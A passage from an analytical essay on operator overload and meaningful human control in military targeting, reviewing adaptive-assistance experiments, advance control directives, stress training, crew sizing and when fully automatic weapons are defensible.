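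| Attention on the wrong task, with only routine identifications waiting | Makes contacts that need no action less conspicuous |

When Fuchs tested each kind separately, none significantly improved performance, and some had side effects. Making contacts less conspicuous shortened the average spell of misdirected attention but made such spells more frequent. It also made hostile contacts harder to anticipate, because they stayed faint until they came close. When the software identified contacts automatically, more people thought this affected their workload badly than thought it helped. Fuchs suspects that the sudden changes distracted them or that they had to work out what had changed.

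In the next experiment, the system could choose among all five. Sixteen members of the institute's staff, all new to the task, worked through two 24-minute scenarios, one with help and one without. Each scenario had about six new tasks a minute. With help, they completed 17 per cent more tasks in the right order of priority and had 24 per cent fewer lapses in performance. Overdue warnings stayed overdue for about 6 seconds on average instead of 16. The system also diagnosed critically high workload for almost three and a half minutes less per scenario.

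However, people did not feel they were making less effort, and they did not misidentify significantly fewer contacts. The second result is more worrying for a targeting system, because faster work does not protect people whose lorry an operator mistakes for a launcher. The drop in diagnosed workload is also hard to interpret, because one of the five readings is the number of open tasks. Software that holds tasks back may lower that reading without making the person's thinking any easier.

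The obvious next test would be with navy operators. Fraunhofer FKIE (2026) announced in May that its partnership with the German Navy would continue indefinitely, which should make these operators easier to find.

### A third crew member in the cockpit

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich tries to help crews before anything goes wrong. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for military helicopter crews who also direct several reconnaissance drones. The assistant has a list of every task the crew may have to do, with eight scores for each task's demands on seeing, hearing, thinking and responding. It puts the coming tasks on a timeline, adds up their scores using Wickens's rules for conflicts between tasks, and looks for moments when the total will be too high. Designers make similar workload predictions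 before they build a system, but the assistant makes them during the flight.

The assistant leaves the crew alone as long as possible. If they overlook an important task but could still manage it, the assistant sends a message to alert them. If the extra task would overload them, the assistant simplifies their work, for example by offering a solution that they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only if the crew cannot handle it and failure would be very dangerous.

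In one simulated mission, a pilot took off with a heavy load while enemy troops approached the landing zone. He had not yet gone through the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. Flying the take-off and keeping track of the helicopter's position both needed his eyes and spatial thinking, so the assistant completed the checklist. The pilot rated the assistant's support 6 out of 7.

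Brand and Schulte examined 45 such interventions with the pilots. The pilots felt supported in 84 per cent of them and found 87 per cent useful. They clearly understood which type of help they were getting in only 78 per cent, so in about ten cases the assistant acted on the displays, plans or controls of a helicopter in flight without the pilots fully understanding what it was doing. The assistant also prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment.

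The crews never flew the same missions without the assistant, so the trial cannot show how often they would have noticed the landing gear themselves. A pilot's approval of an intervention is also weak evidence that it improved the flight. In Fuchs's first experiment, people liked several kinds of help that had no measurable effect on their performance.

### When help gets in the way

As Rowan's experiments suggested, a changeover takes effort even when software is taking over a person's work. It may take more when the person has to take the work back. In an experiment in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), heart rate and skin conductance indicated that people directing a robot swarm were less stressed while the robots carried out their tasks without help, and more stressed when a sequence of tasks failed and the operator had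 to step in. Such software may lower the average strain of a mission but still leave people to handle its most stressful moments.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that unexpectedly hands control to the driver in difficult traffic. The driver has no real chance to prevent a crash but gets the blame for it. A targeting system could do the same to an operator. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and 30 to check a vehicle, the software should not hand back the task with 20 seconds left. If nobody can take over in time, it is better to leave the vehicle unapproved as a target.

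Engineers also disagree about how much the person should decide when software takes over. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, present STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for comparing different arrangements. A pilot in a simulated Rafale jet has to hit ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. A pilot study compared three modes:

| | No assistance | Autopilot that the pilot switches on | AI that offers to take over |
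|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

In the third mode, the AI recommended taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot could accept or refuse. The results look good, but the paper gives neither the number of participants nor a significance test. The averages would fit four people who flew each mode twice, with three targets per flight, which would make the difference between 13 and 8 per cent a single missed strike. If they flew the modes in the order the paper lists them, they had also practised the mission more by the time they flew with the AI. The study does show that the simulator can produce such comparisons, which was its main purpose.

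Leaving the choice to the pilot has a weakness, since overloaded people, like the platoon leader in the tank trial, may not realise they need help. Considering an offer of help also takes attention. But software that takes over by itself may act on a wrong diagnosis of the pilot's state, and pilots who don't expect the change may fight it. Paul and colleagues intend to let the AI "bypass human action selection" when time is very short.

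Letting software take over when the operator is too busy seems reasonable for steering away from a hillside, but not for approving a strike. If it took over approvals, the weapon would become fully automatic when people were least able to notice its mistakes. The commander and crew should therefore agree before the mission which tasks the software may take over by itself, which it may only offer to take over, and which it must leave alone. The software should announce each change, and the operator should be able to reverse it with one action.

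All these systems respond to overload or misdirected attention rather than distress. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a civilian study of people steering two robotic arms, tested help that adapted to operators' emotional state. This help eased their frustration without reducing their sense of control, but the group that received it reported a higher mental workload than both other groups in the first two tasks. Frustration with a robot arm is also very different from guilt about a death.

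Schmitz-Hübsch and Fuchs (2020) concluded that analysing emotional states in naval work requires a separate model for each person. The University of Stuttgart's project with Fraunhofer FKIE, *Diagnosis of emotional user states for affect-adaptive systems in safety-critical environments*, groups people by how their emotions affect their performance, but had yet to test the complete diagnosis. Even a perfect diagnosis would not determine how the software should respond, because calming an operator who is upset about a child beside the target could do harm.

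### Deciding before the mission

A commander can spend hours before a mission considering where force is acceptable, but an operator may have only seconds during it. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people decide before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, in which they decide as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think but less accurate information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many of these decisions as possible in advance and leaving people to make adjustments during the mission.

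In the vehicle example, the commander could decide before take-off that nobody may attack a vehicle that is within 200 metres of a house or that only one sensor has recognised. If these two rules exclude nine of the twelve vehicles, the operator has 120 seconds to check the remaining three and needs only 90. Utilisation falls from 300 per cent to 75 per cent, which is still slightly above the usual ceiling. The rules help only if the software applies them reliably. If it fails to recognise a farmhouse under trees, the operator has to notice the mistake.

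Soldiers may prefer deciding in advance to constantly approving what robots do. Van Diggelen and colleagues let eight soldiers try a rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in virtual reality. Several said control was important to them, but they did not want to have to approve many of the robot's activities to get it. The researchers decided to limit communication between soldiers and robots in the next design. But participants felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, so people who decide in advance still need updates on what the robots are doing.

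Devitt proposes writing such decisions down in "advance control directives". She argues that training can speed up intuitive reactions to some extent, but not careful deliberation, so commanders have to deliberate before the mission. They would practise with the autonomous system in a simulator that slows down fast events and speeds up slow ones, until they knew the system well enough to take responsibility for what it does. The directive would also cover the system's failures to act. For example, it would set out whether an uncrewed vessel should give away its position to help a ship in distress.

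Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they want if they can no longer decide. She is open about its weaknesses, and reports plenty of evidence that such documents often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes, and the situation at the end is rarely the one the patient and doctors discussed. She hopes that weapons will be easier to plan for because designers can restrict what a machine does, and because the machine will not reconsider the agreement. But most of the uncertainty in war comes from the enemy and civilians, who are not party to the agreement.

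Suppose that at 08:00 a commander permits attacks on lorries on a road because only the enemy uses it. At 10:00 a bridge collapses elsewhere, and families start to flee along the same road in lorries. The permission still applies, although the reason for it no longer holds. A person watching the road might notice mattresses on the roofs, but software that looks only for lorries would classify the families' vehicles as targets.

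The commander can limit this danger by having the permission expire after an hour, or as soon as traffic on the road doubles. But a twelve-hour mission then needs at least twelve decisions, and if renewing becomes a routine click, the commander has the same problem as the operator who approves everything. Directives therefore work best where conditions change slowly or predictably. The soldiers in the virtual reality trial pointed out that missions rarely go exactly as planned.

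### What the Navy learned from the Vincennes

In 1990, two years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers worked on both the displays and the crews. One display plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, so the crew could see at once whether it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, which could counter the kind of fixation investigators suspected on the Vincennes.

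Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise signs of stress in each other and to change how they worked together when it rose. For example, members passed on important information without waiting for a busy leader to ask for it. In simulated air defence, the trained teams improved and did better than teams without this training. A commander can introduce this habit without buying new equipment.

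The programme also produced stress exposure training, which James Driskell and Joan Johnston described in three stages. Trainees first learn how stress affects people, for example by narrowing their attention. They then practise skills for dealing with it, such as controlling their breathing or returning to the most important task. Finally, they do their real job while instructors gradually increase the stress, because trainees who started with the worst case might learn only that they cannot cope.

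In 1996, Teresa Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants, and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. In a 2001 experiment, Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that the benefit of stress training carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task. This matters for the military because instructors cannot foresee everything that will frighten a crew.

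Practice may help less with decisions about whether to shoot than with aim. Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans had police officers practise against opponents who fired back with soap cartridges, and afterwards threat no longer worsened the officers' aim. But in a later study with the small cannon described earlier, officers still made more wrong shooting decisions when the cannon was switched on, even after practice. A crew that training has made calm and accurate may therefore still fire at the wrong target.

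Nobody can say whether TADMUS would have saved the airliner, because its trials took place in simulators and shootings of this kind are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Still, the trials provide better evidence than most of the adaptive systems have so far, especially for training.

### Enough people, and enough rest

A control station that runs around the clock needs someone in the seat for 168 hours a week. That is about 34 hours each for five operators but 56 for three, before allowing for illness, training and report writing. A planner who cuts two of the five posts may therefore push the remaining operators past 50 hours a week, the level above which American drone crews reported more distress.

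Armed forces keep reducing crews because people are expensive and hard to recruit. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) describe a continuing trend towards fewer people handling more information, and warn that these people may be overwhelmed when a lot happens at once. A planner should therefore set the crew size by the busiest few minutes of the mission, even if some of the crew have little to do the rest of the time.

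A second operator does not always double what a crew can check. Two people who each check six of the twelve vehicles need three minutes instead of six, still one minute more than they have, and they also have to agree who checks which vehicles. If both look at the same vehicle on the same screen, they save no time, and Skitka's experiments suggest that they may not catch more errors either.

A better shift schedule can help without adding positions. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School compared two schedules on the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz. On one, sailors worked five hours and had ten off, so they slept at different times from day to day. On the other, they worked three hours and had nine off, always at the same times of day. Sailors on the fixed schedule reacted faster and were in a better mood.

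Selection can identify people who keep track of several things at once, but it is much worse at predicting who will suffer later. Roberto Rona and colleagues followed British service members whose mental health they had assessed before the Iraq war. They concluded in 2006 that screening before deployment would not have reduced later illness or predicted PTSD. A force that relies on choosing tough people may therefore be overconfident, and the people it chooses may find it harder to admit that they are struggling.

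Screening people afterwards has not worked much better. In a trial with about 10,000 British troops returning from Afghanistan, Rona's group gave some of them advice based on their answers to a mental health questionnaire. The advice did not reduce mental disorders or lead more people to seek help. Group discussions look more promising. Amy Adler and colleagues found that, among US soldiers with a lot of combat experience, those who had a structured discussion with their unit had fewer PTSD symptoms four months later than those who had ordinary stress education.

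Care after a mission should also address the practical problems that make a bad strike worse. A commander can take an operator off the next strike, explain what an investigation found, and say clearly if the software misled the crew. None of this requires a diagnosis. But such care comes too late to make an impossible task possible, so a ministry should not use it to justify keeping a bad design.

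### Fewer targets and more time

If the operator still cannot check the vehicles properly, the commander can change the mission. The aircraft could come back, or the crew could attack only the four vehicles they have checked. At a headquarters, the commander can limit the number of cases to what the available reviewers can handle. Suppose three reviewers need ten minutes per case and should spend no more than 70 per cent of their time on reviews. Together they have 3 × 60 × 0.7 = 126 minutes per hour, enough for 12 cases. If the software delivers 30 cases in an hour, the other 18 have to wait or go to another team.

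Such a limit has a price, as another invented example shows. One in ten cases is wrong. Reviewers who rush through 30 cases catch a third of the errors, and reviewers who take their time over 12 catch four fifths:

| | 30 cases an hour | 12 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved | 27 | 10.8 |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 0.24 |
| Correct targets for each wrong one | 13.5 | 45 |

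The slower team wrongly attacks far fewer people or places, but it also does not attack about 16 correct targets every hour. Some of those may be launchers that will fire on a town. The right limit depends on what is on the list, so a commander should be able to raise it for urgent threats, provided that someone records the reason and restores the limit afterwards.

People also need to be able to pause or refuse when a single case seems wrong, because a limit on numbers does not help with that. To make this a real choice, a pause must not count against them in their next assessment. Pausing must also be practical, because an operator who stops watching over friendly troops leaves them unprotected. A second crew could take over, but if they are not told why the first crew refused, the commander can keep asking crews until one agrees.

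Sometimes no change is enough, and the commander should call the mission off. The law already requires this in some cases. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Commanders can argue about how much verification is feasible in two minutes, but they often set that time limit themselves.

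### An enemy who will not slow down

One objection is that an enemy with faster software will attack before twelve careful reviews are finished. Van Diggelen and colleagues list high tempo among the reasons armed forces want autonomous systems, along with lost radio connections and having too many robots to steer individually. Defence companies advertise "kill chain acceleration", which Devitt writes is meant to bypass the limits of human thinking. If one side attacks a launcher within three minutes and the other needs thirty, the slower side may lose its own launchers first.

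The objection that there is no time to slow down is strong when the enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile. It is much weaker for buildings that will still be there tomorrow, though officers sometimes cite the urgency of missile defence to justify rushing those attacks too. For each type of target, planners should ask how long it will stay in place and what would happen if the attack came later. For many targets, taking another ten minutes would make little difference.

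Careless approvals also weaken an army militarily, because a missile fired at a decoy can't be used against a real target. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had used wooden copies of its HIMARS rocket launchers to draw at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from a Ukrainian official, who had an interest in making the Russians look foolish, but armies have long used decoys. Enemies gain more from decoys the faster an army approves whatever its software recognises.

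Mistaken attacks can also kill the army's own people, as happened in the Patriot incidents, or anger governments whose airfields and ports it needs. An army that checks everything may still lose because it acts too late. But it can't judge its speed by approvals an hour, because only attacks on the right targets should count.

### When no human should approve each shot

For some tasks, full automation may be more responsible than asking a person to approve each action. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against missiles. Crews use its automatic mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. A sailor who had one second to approve each burst would add delay but almost no judgement. Removing this approval step would make it clearer that responsibility lies with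 the commander who switched the system on and the people who tested it.

The argument depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose an automatic system is about to fire at 100 objects that it has classified as missiles. A person with a few seconds to object would save half of any friendly aircraft among them, but would also wrongly stop one in twenty shots at real missiles:

| Objects classified as missiles | Aircraft the person saves | Missiles the person lets through |
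|---|---|---|
| 98 missiles, 2 friendly aircraft | 1 | About 5 |
| 20 missiles, 80 friendly aircraft | 40 | 1 |

In the first case, the person probably does more harm than good, since each of the five missiles could sink a ship. In the second, removing the person would be indefensible. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was closer to the second case. According to a US Defense Science Board report, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even software that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile was likely to do so eventually.

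Opponents of full automation have further reasons. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time, and wants a ban on those that attack people. A person can also notice something no designer thought of, such as a pilot waving from a damaged aircraft. A crew with an automatic mode may also use it in places nobody tested it for.

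Supporters of full automation can answer that people under fire make terrible mistakes too. They can rightly add that a tired operator who approves everything offers no protection, but not every operator is tired, and a commander can often replace one who is. Full automation is easiest to defend when the system attacks objects rather than people, waiting would probably lead to deaths, tests have shown how often the system makes mistakes in that setting, and a person cannot be given more time to decide. A ship that sails from the open sea into a busy strait no longer meets these conditions, so someone on board must be responsible for noticing the change and switching the automatic mode off.
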